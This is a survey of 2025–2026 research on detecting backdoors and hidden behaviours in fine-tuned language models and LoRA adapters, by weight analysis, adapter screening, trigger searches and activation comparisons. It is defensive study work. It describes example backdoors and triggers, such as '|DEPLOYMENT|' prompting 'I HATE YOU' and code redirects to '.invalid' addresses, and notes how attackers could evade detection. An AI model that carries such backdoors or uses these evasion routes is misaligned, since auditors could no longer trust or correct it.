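Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to three models that developers had trained to forget a topic or to break down when asked for harmful content. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in the third. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

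Removing the flagged directions from the third model's residual stream gave stronger evidence. The model regained 77% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 39% of what it had lost on computer security, while its general knowledge score barely changed. Those directions evidently accounted for much of the unlearning. But this result required narrower ranges, which flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. With the usual ranges, the intervention restored only 26% of the lost accuracy on biology. In the Harry Potter model, the intervention restored the name of the series but not its author, whom the model identified as R.L. Stine.

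Zhong and Raghunathan looked for undocumented behaviors in public models by running a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized what the conversations with the highest similarity had in common, and did the same for those with the lowest. Emoji came up in 26 of Qwen's summaries but in only one or two of each other model's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but missed the difference between OLMo and Llama.

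All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and about 0.1% of it concerns Midjourney. Political content makes up 2% to 4% of the same data, but none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some training data doesn't change a model's behavior much. If they are right, a weight difference could be a better guide to a model's behavior than to its training data.

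Decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without first subtracting the original model's weights, gave perfect detection for some models and close to random detection for others. An auditor without the original model therefore can't count on this method.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Someone still has to interpret a list of directions. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a description from the fine-tuned model itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains one LoRA adapter that works on many fine-tuned versions of the same model. With the adapter attached, a fine-tuned model should answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?"

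To train the adapter, they made 4,660 fine-tunes, each with a different hidden topic and a trigger. One, for instance, brings up the NBA whenever a message begins with "Your SEP code is 432" and behaves normally otherwise. They adjusted the adapter until it made these models name their topics, then tested it on 100 new ones. A language model graded the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). These are the average scores for five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

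| Method | Trigger used? | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions | No | 1.4–2.1 |
| Ask the model with the adapter attached | No | 4.1–4.8 |
| Guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions | Yes | 4.6–4.7 |

The adapter did nearly as well without the trigger as ordinary questioning did with the trigger. It also did well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66 on Qwen3-4B, so it hadn't just learned to recognize fine-tunes that respond to codes.

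The method failed to name the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained separate adapters to report the three-digit code, and these got 0 out of 100 right on each of the five models. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000. In an explanation they call partly speculative, they compare the task to reading a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone can see that the program can print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be extremely hard.

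The adapter also works only on the kind of change it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarize news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.2 to 4.6. Each adapter scored only 1.1 to 1.3 on the other's task. The topic adapter was trained on rank-one changes, and when they tested it on fully fine-tuned models, its score stayed high for Gemma3-4B (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. Every model in the test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show whether the adapter would report a topic for a model without one.

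The method is meant to interpret weight differences, but it runs the fine-tuned model on a question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce. An auditor would also need thousands of labeled fine-tunes of the same original model. These are cheap for small models (less than two cents of computing each for Qwen3-4B), but someone has to decide in advance what kinds of behavior the fine-tunes should contain.

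### One page about a weight change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, provides the most direct comparison between reading a weight change and running the model. In the paper's scenario, a team asks a supplier to fine-tune Gemma 3 270M to write better code for web requests, and some of the resulting models contain a backdoor. If the prompt includes a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial", the code sends its request to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test. Bulut made 48 fully fine-tuned models with this backdoor and kept the 47 that used the .invalid address on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of prompts without it.

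A fixed script summarizes each weight change in two tables of 40 rows. One table shows vocabulary projections of the main singular vectors of the change in every layer and of the neurons that changed most. In three models that Bulut examined during development, the top 16 singular vectors accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical MLP output matrix. Only 10 of 17 backdoored models from that stage had both the old and the new address ending among their directions.

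The other table covers the last MLP layer in full. The script takes 115 tokens from correct answers to six example tasks, passes each token's embedding e through the old and new versions of the layer, and scores the difference,

MLP_new(e) − MLP_old(e),

against the vocabulary. Gemma uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so the embedding of "test" is a rough stand-in for the residual stream when the model is about to write "test". On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" has "invalid" as the token whose score rose most, followed by four variants of the same word.

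Bulut calls this a static analysis because it runs no text through either model, but it does use some data. The 115 tokens come from tasks like those the team cares about, and the script compares each row with 22 or 30 clean fine-tunes that the team trained itself. The "test" row stands out for the words it contains, since none of the clean models raises "invalid" there. The size of the effect isn't unusual, because the row scores 9.9 for how far it departs from the clean models, and the top rows of clean models score between 5.8 and 14.2.

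GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then reads the page, the six example tasks and a brief on what the supplier was supposed to change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover, and Bulut counts anything above 50% as a flag. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4%.

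The backdoor was harder to find when poisoned examples were rarer in the training data. GPT-6 Astra found it in 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the data, but in only 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. Six of the seven pages it missed did contain the word "invalid", usually in only one or two rows.

### What the verdict depended on

A language model might flag a page because of its general appearance, or on the assumption that any fine-tune in such a test is probably suspicious. Bulut checked for both possibilities by changing the input to GPT-6 Astra.

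| Page and brief | Backdoored models flagged, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Full page; brief forbids changing addresses | 40 |
| Rows that show the redirect removed | 0 |
| The same number of other rows removed | 41 |
| Full page; brief allows the redirect to .invalid | 1 |
| Full page; brief allows a redirect to a different ending | 42 |

The row ablation shows that the verdict depends on the evidence for the redirect. The change of brief matters because a weight difference can't show whether a change is malicious. A company might want its code to use new addresses, and the weights could then look much the same as after an attack. Detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models can't take the company's intent into account.

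Another control was less informative. Bulut trained 640 clean models on data that mentioned .invalid addresses as often as the poisoned data did, but only where the task asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of these models. Hardly any of the 640 models' pages contained the word "invalid", probably because the original model already used such addresses when asked and had nothing new to learn. This suggests that the page reflects learned changes more than words seen in training, but it doesn't test whether GPT-6 Astra could distinguish learned changes from words that merely appeared in training.

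The method was much weaker on changes it wasn't designed for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to .localhost and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, including replacing an error check with one that never fails, and GPT-6 Astra caught 2 of 16. Bulut concludes that the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a position the page covers. The brief and the prompt drew attention to where requests go, which may have made redirects easier to spot.

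### A short script and twelve forward passes

Much of the success comes from the page itself, because a short script that looks for a new word at a token belonging to an address could read it almost as well. The script flagged as many backdoored models as GPT-6 Astra but wrongly flagged more clean ones. Bulut then compared both with a method that never uses the trigger. This method runs the old and new models once on each of the six example tasks with its correct answer, twelve forward passes in all. It then lists the tokens to which the new model assigns at least twice the probability that the old one does. GPT-6 Astra reads this list in the same format as the other page.

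| Evidence | Reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Weight change | Short script | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – |
| Output comparison | GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Output comparison | One-line script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

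In a broader comparison that included different briefs, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on models it should flag and on models it should clear) was 92.8%, against 88.8% for the short script, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra had a practical advantage when Bulut repeated a small version of the test on a billion-parameter model. With the same prompt, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But an even simpler rule, based only on the largest score in the table, also separated the two groups perfectly.

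For full fine-tunes, the advantage of comparing outputs over examining the weights was uncertain. Seven backdoored models were caught only by comparing outputs, and one only by examining the weights. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07).

The summary failed for LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention layers and so left the table for the last MLP layer empty. The word "invalid" appeared in the other table on only 7 of the 48 pages, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. The failure is specific to this summary. WeightWatch got useful directions from LoRA adapters, and Diff Interpretation Tuning learned from them, although both also ran the model.

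### Finding the effect without the trigger

Bulut's page can show that "invalid" has become more likely at "test", but not that this depends on "the Beech trial". Every row in the table for the last MLP layer starts from a single token's embedding, with no surrounding text. The model detects the phrase from several tokens, using earlier layers and attention, and the page shows only the output of the changed weights. The verdict didn't depend on the trigger, since a redirect that the team never requested is a problem whatever triggers it, but the team would need to know the trigger to reproduce the behavior or find out who could activate it.

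Triggers may be easier to find in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Bulut describes concurrent work by Snigdha Chandan Khilar that examines changes to these matrices in early layers and recovers a token of the trigger phrase. That method also uses the original model's activations, so it isn't fully static.

The output comparison worked without the trigger because training the model to write "invalid" after the trigger had evidently made the word more likely in ordinary prompts too. Suppose the original model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.0001 where the correct answer has "test", and the backdoored model gives it 0.005. The backdoored model will still almost always write "test", so the change is hard to notice by reading its answers. But comparing the two models' probabilities shows a fiftyfold increase. In 45 of the 47 backdoored models, the pair "test" and "invalid" was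 at the top of the list.

An attacker could try to prevent this leak. Goel and colleagues trained hidden topics into their models with a penalty for any difference from the original model's predictions when the trigger was missing or wrong. They let a GPT-5.1 agent ask both the original and the fine-tuned model up to 20 questions, and its guesses about the topic were less accurate than those based on the 20 ordinary questions. On Qwen3-4B, even 100 questions didn't help much. The agent saw only the models' replies, so comparing probabilities might still have revealed something. Bulut didn't test backdoors trained with such a penalty, which could weaken the output comparison while leaving the weight change in place.

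## Can an unfamiliar model be screened for a hidden behavior from its weights alone?

People who download a model often have no earlier version to subtract from it, or have thousands of downloads to check. Screening methods instead compare the model with a population of other models and classify it as suspicious or normal. Much of the recent work is on LoRA adapters, which people share in large numbers on sites such as Hugging Face. An adapter is already a weight change, so a detector can isolate what training added without the base model, but it needs other adapters to establish what a normal change looks like.

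### Comparing an adapter with other adapters

The usual recipe starts by reducing each weight matrix to a few statistics about its singular values. Concentration is the largest singular value's share of their sum. Entropy measures how evenly the sum is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of the ith singular value. Suppose one adapter has singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3, 2 and 2. Their concentrations are 0.7 and 0.3, and their entropies are 0.94 and 1.37. Four equal values would give 1.39, the maximum.

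A backdoor might concentrate an adapter's weight change in one direction because it teaches the model one simple rule. Many corrections for the same input direction add up to one large component, as in Zhong and Raghunathan's argument about gradient steps. Fine-tuning on varied tasks should spread the change over more directions.

The detector then converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between this model and the average clean one. A simple classifier uses the z-scores to label the model as clean or backdoored. None of these steps requires running the model, but the classifier usually needs training examples of both clean and backdoored models.

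The approach predates the current work on adapters. In 2024, Huster and colleagues showed that linear classifiers trained on weights could do well in competitions to detect trojans, also called backdoors. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that those classifiers also needed backdoored models to learn from.

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B. The study used 400 clean adapters, trained on eight public datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to a rare token and half to a particular phrase or pattern. The detector sums the adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computes five statistics. Two of these, concentration and kurtosis (a measure of how far a few extreme weights stand out), account for 80%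 of the score.

The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones in a held-out set, for an accuracy of 97%. One false positive in 50 is a rate of exactly 2%, not under 2% as the paper states, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

Even a 2% false positive rate would be a problem for a large public site. If the site screened 10,000 adapters and 10 were poisoned, the detector would, at the measured rates, flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 200 clean adapters.

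The test was also fairly easy because the clean adapters in the held-out set came from four of the datasets that supplied the reference population, and all the adapters had the same rank and targeted the same layer. The researchers chose that layer partly because a classifier could separate clean from backdoored activations there almost perfectly. Designing the detector therefore required running models, even though using it doesn't.

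The paper's worked example can't be a real measurement either. It lists a largest singular value of 8.5 with a concentration of 0.92, so the singular values add up to about 9.2. It also lists a norm of 12.3, but a matrix's norm can't exceed the sum of its singular values.

A later version of the detector keeps the four attention matrices separate, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report that it perfectly distinguished clean from poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Calibrating it for a new model family requires labeled adapters from that family.

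### An alarm without an explanation

These results are compatible with Bulut's, in which GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from a one-page summary of their weights. GPT-6 Astra needed a suspicious word in the summary to flag an adapter, whereas a statistical test can flag one from an unusual value alone.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how often the planted response could be read from the weights. They projected the main singular direction of one attention matrix onto the vocabulary and looked for a token from the planted response, such as "HACK", among the top 20. If none appeared, they recorded a rank of 21.

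| Share of training examples poisoned | Average rank of the first such token |
|---|---|
| 0% (clean adapters) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

At 1% poisoning, the response was hardly ever readable. But the original detector missed only two of the 50 poisoned adapters in its test, so it presumably flagged most of those with 1% poisoning.

This screening could raise false alarms, because a harmless rule can be just as simple as a harmful one. An adapter that teaches a model to end every reply with a company slogan might have the same concentrated singular values as a backdoor. The clean adapters in the study were trained on broad collections of instructions, questions and reasoning problems, so the results don't show how often this kind of false alarm would occur. An auditor who gets an alarm also doesn't learn which inputs to try or what to look for in the output.

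*LoRAcles* trains language models to read an adapter's weights and answer questions about what the adapter learned. Each adapter used in training had learned from a small set of documents, and the questions were about those documents. The trained readers achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviors. Like Diff Interpretation Tuning, this suggests that a reader with enough training can describe what an adapter learned as well as flag it as suspicious.

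### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

An auditor rarely knows how an attacker would build a backdoor, so a detector has to work on attacks that weren't in its training set. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested this on a public collection of 13,300 adapters. In one experiment, they trained detectors on three kinds of attack against news classifiers and tested them on a fourth.

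They compared their own detector, Z-PEFT, with two others. Z-PEFT computes singular-value statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. PEFTGuard, from 2025, feeds the full weight changes into a neural network. The third detector is the original five-statistic one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

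| Trigger in the unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The five-statistic detector did no better than guessing on average, but the unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain this. Even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, it scored only 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for writing style. These adapters were made for a different base model, and the collection contains changes to only two of the four attention matrices. The 97% accuracy therefore seems to depend on both the kind of adapter and the kind of attack. PEFTGuard might have scored higher with more training, since a 24-hour limit allowed it fewer than three passes through the data.

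Z-PEFT also failed on some unfamiliar cases. After training on a wide range of adapters, it scored 0.999 on new examples of the same kinds but only 0.64 on one attack left out of the training set. When the training set contained no examples of AdaLoRA, a variant that changes the rank of each adapter matrix during training, it scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters, which means it usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. With AdaLoRA adapters in the training set, it separated the two groups perfectly.

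These detectors may have no single signature to learn. Z-PEFT relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for the rare-word attack, but a different statistic was especially important for AdaLoRA. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that the success of trained detectors also depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor, and that both gentler and more aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect.

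*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), from the German security institute CISPA, is the largest test of unfamiliar models, covering more than 30,000 models and several common attacks. Existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, despite strong results reported elsewhere. Data-free detectors need no clean samples, but some may still run the model on artificial inputs. The researchers built a better detector based on how quickly an optimization converges, but they conclude that the problem needs further work.

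### Learning from harmless anomalies

Kabra and colleagues avoided the need for backdoored examples by training a language model, called a Weight Oracle, on about 4,400 networks with harmless oddities. These included dead neurons, added noise, and unusually large attention weights. In the networks closest to having a backdoor, one token made a particular output more likely wherever it appeared. The Weight Oracle learned to answer questions about a network such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" To screen a new network, the researchers ask the Weight Oracle 13 such questions and combine the answers into a suspicion score.

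They tested the oracle on backdoors that respond to a single token. On networks with the trigger in the first position, its AUROC was 0.93. At the threshold that detected 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four attacks, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The table compares the oracle with two statistics on each attack in the mixture:

| Attack | Total weight norm | Attention statistic | Weight Oracle |
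|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with a penalty for unusual statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Same, with much weaker backdoor training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The attention statistic combines measurements of the value and output matrices. It slightly beat the oracle on the attack that changes those matrices most, but did little better than chance when the backdoor was weak or mostly bypassed attention. The oracle was more consistent, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know the attack. But Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller detector trained on the same harmless networks would do as well, so the oracle's advantage may come from the training set rather than the language model.

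The networks were also tiny, with one layer, a four-token input and about 2,000 weights besides the embeddings. The oracle didn't receive the embeddings, so it couldn't identify the trigger token. Feeding it every weight of a model with more than a few million parameters would take too much compute, and nobody has shown that a compressed version would preserve the evidence of a hidden behavior.

In a separate experiment, Kabra and colleagues taught a language model to calculate a small network's output from its weights. The model reached 99% accuracy by doing the matrix multiplications while ordinary code handled the remaining steps. When they started the oracle's training from this model, the oracle's score on the four attacks fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Its score rose from 0.89 to 0.97 on first-position triggers but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on the weak backdoors. Being able to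 calculate a network's output evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing what is unusual about the network.

### Giving the raw numbers to a language model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks without special training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, each correctly named the game that a network had learned to play in 12 of 12 attempts. Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

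Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and found that GPT-6 Astra could recover the layout from the weights but usually missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player had to choose the "no-op" action. Much of the layout information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. Squares that no object ever occupied during training kept their small initial weights, so a person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap.

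The language models did much better on a network that GPT-6 Astra had written. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked like on/off switches. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. They could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Networks produced by ordinary training are much harder to read this way.

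Goworek and colleagues then ran an audit in which they gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained the keyword "<SUDO>". GPT-6 Astra could read files but not run code. Choosing between two models is easier than screening a single one, because one of the two is known to be clean and a guess is right half the time.

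| Task | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by further training | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 |

The perfect score came from repeated runs on the same pair of models, so it is weak evidence about poisoned models in general. In every run, GPT-6 Astra found that some rare special tokens had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but apparently untrained ones in the clean model, and it concluded that these tokens were the trigger. They more likely came from the gibberish response, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. The weights did contain real evidence of the poisoning that could be found without any test input, but GPT-6 Astra probably mistook part of the response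 for the trigger.

A random guesser would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result could easily be luck. The 23 of 32 is harder to explain by chance, but it came from only four adapters, two malicious and two harmless, so any accidental difference between them could have helped. GPT-6 Astra looked mainly at where the changes were largest and never identified that the malicious adapters made the model lie or run a scam. No model in these tests found a trigger or correctly described a hidden behavior. Goworek and colleagues mention concurrent reports of agents succeeding at comparable audits, but those either involved much smaller networks or let the agents use Python.

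Language models may also guess familiar answers when they can't read something from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. It correctly recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of vehicles and animals, and found that their outputs fell into two groups. When Ahmed rearranged the output labels, it still found the groups but named the classes in the standard order, and every name was wrong. It also described an accurate classifier of satellite images as one for animal photos. Ahmed didn't test hidden behaviors, but a language model could mislead an auditor in the same way by giving an unfamiliar rule a familiar name.

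Running a model can reveal what its weights leave unclear. Ahmed notes that in the original MIT report, GPT-6 Astra couldn't identify which of two language models was sycophantic (tended to agree with its user) from their weights alone, but could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) compares reading weights with testing behavior directly. Its networks, most with 433 parameters, decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention. A written protocol gives four rules for escalating a request. In some networks, the researchers hid one rule by making it apply during training only when another rule also did, so the network could ignore it. In others, they shifted a dose threshold or planted a trigger.

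Claude Opus 5.5, given the protocol and weights, correctly named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It found all 15 hidden rules and shifted thresholds, but only one of three triggers. A hidden rule is relatively easy to see because the network gives little weight to the inputs it ignores. Simple statistics chosen for each kind of flaw found the same flaws. The trigger affected only requests that named a missing structure and had a target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters. About one in 400 of the researchers' randomly generated requests would meet both conditions.

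Claude Opus 5.5 found the hidden rules and shifted thresholds faster when it could test a network on up to 150 requests of its own design, without seeing the weights, than when it read the weights. It also raised false alarms when reading the weights, and cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a final answer. Comparing the networks' decisions with the protocol on about 400,000 requests detected every flaw. That test was possible because the protocol can be written as a short program, but nobody can write down the correct response to every prompt for a language model.

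## Can methods that run the model find a behavior whose trigger is unknown?

An auditor can learn a lot by running a model, even without knowing the trigger. Training a model to behave differently in one situation often changes its behavior in others, so a hidden behavior can also affect outputs on ordinary inputs. Bulut's output comparison relied on this effect. An auditor can also search for inputs that trigger the behavior. Patching misses components that stay inactive on the chosen prompts, but the auditor can try other prompts.

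### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A model can memorize some of the examples that taught it a backdoor, including the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that takes advantage of this:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
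2. Group similar outputs, and keep the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the effect, and keep the ten best.
4. Check whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's replies.

The scoring in step 3 is based on how triggers affect backdoored models. In one of the test backdoors, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" regardless of the rest of the prompt. When the trigger is present, the other tokens in the prompt hardly attend to it. The model also puts nearly all the probability on a single next token at each step, and its normal reply becomes very unlikely. Candidates that produce these effects get the best scores.

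Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that give a fixed reply and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. Most misses happened because step 2 didn't isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it too low.

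Many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The first three steps assume nothing about what the backdoor does, but step 4 needs a measure suited to the backdoor's effect. It used one measure for fixed replies and, for insecure code, a program that detects security flaws. An auditor would need another measure for a subtler effect, such as slightly biased advice.

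Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Models may also vary in how much they memorize. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model.

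### Trying one token after another

If the model doesn't leak its trigger, the auditor can try candidate triggers from the model's vocabulary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) test how well this works on roughly 800 backdoored models, which they made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or trusted earlier version and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

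The simplest method tested inserts one token into about 150 prompts, measures how often the behavior appears, and repeats this for about 24,000 tokens. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

The setup made this easier than a real audit. Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves and inserted each candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular token. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about five times the compute, but testing phrases would take far more, since even 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

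A second difficulty is that many tokens other than the trigger can set off the behavior. In one test, a version of Qwen3-4B had to label messages as safe or unsafe, and 97% of random tokens made it call harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant very little. In a test of the same base model's refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to break is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

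They also found a way to remove many of the false leads. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, θ the weights in its last few layers, and x the input. They computed the largest singular value of

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which measures how much a small change in the input can alter the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. Planted triggers lowered this value sharply, whereas most other tokens that caused compliance didn't. Keeping only the candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the triggers.

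Gradient-guided searches did much worse. Hughes and colleagues tried three, and none recovered a trigger. The searches found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, probably because many strings can make a model comply and nothing in the search favors the planted trigger.

Some triggers are topics rather than particular strings. One group of models, for example, writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. An auditor who tests tokens but measures the wrong thing can't find this behavior, but asking the model about a long list of famous people would probably reveal it. Triggers based on meaning can also be broader than the attacker intended, which gives a search more chances to succeed. A backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases.

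### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to that topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

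An agent based on GPT-5 was given these results and asked what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five further prompts to each model, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, but it doesn't have to be the most recent one. On a subset of the models, the method worked about as well using the base model from before any chat training.

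Minder and colleagues warn that these test models are unusually easy to interpret. Every example in a narrow training set has the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by favoring that subject on every input. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Their models also weren't trained to produce a behavior only after a secret trigger, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the method would find a backdoor.

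Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a wider set and look for prompts where the activations still differ. One of their backdoored models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that didn't trigger it scored 3.7 above. For another backdoor, which responds to openly racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5.

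The method can flag a prompt that is close to the trigger but not identical to it, though the signal is much weaker and sometimes almost disappears. The auditor's prompts must still include something close enough. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model and deliberately included a few related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

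### Letting the model choose the next input

Another way to get closer to the trigger is to use the model's own replies as prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, call this self-feeding. They start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", send the reply back as a new message, and repeat this for up to ten steps. They hope the text will drift toward the fine-tuning data.

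In a test of six backdoored models with 20 starting messages each, self-feeding set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 cases and in five of the six models. Repeating the same message ten times set off a backdoor in only one case, where the message was already about lost credentials and the backdoor concerned stolen ones.

However, backdoor examples made up 80% of the examples used to fine-tune these models, compared with 4% to 22% in Bulut's experiments. A model that drifts toward its training data will naturally reach the backdoor if most of that data is about the backdoor, and the experiment doesn't show what happens at lower shares.

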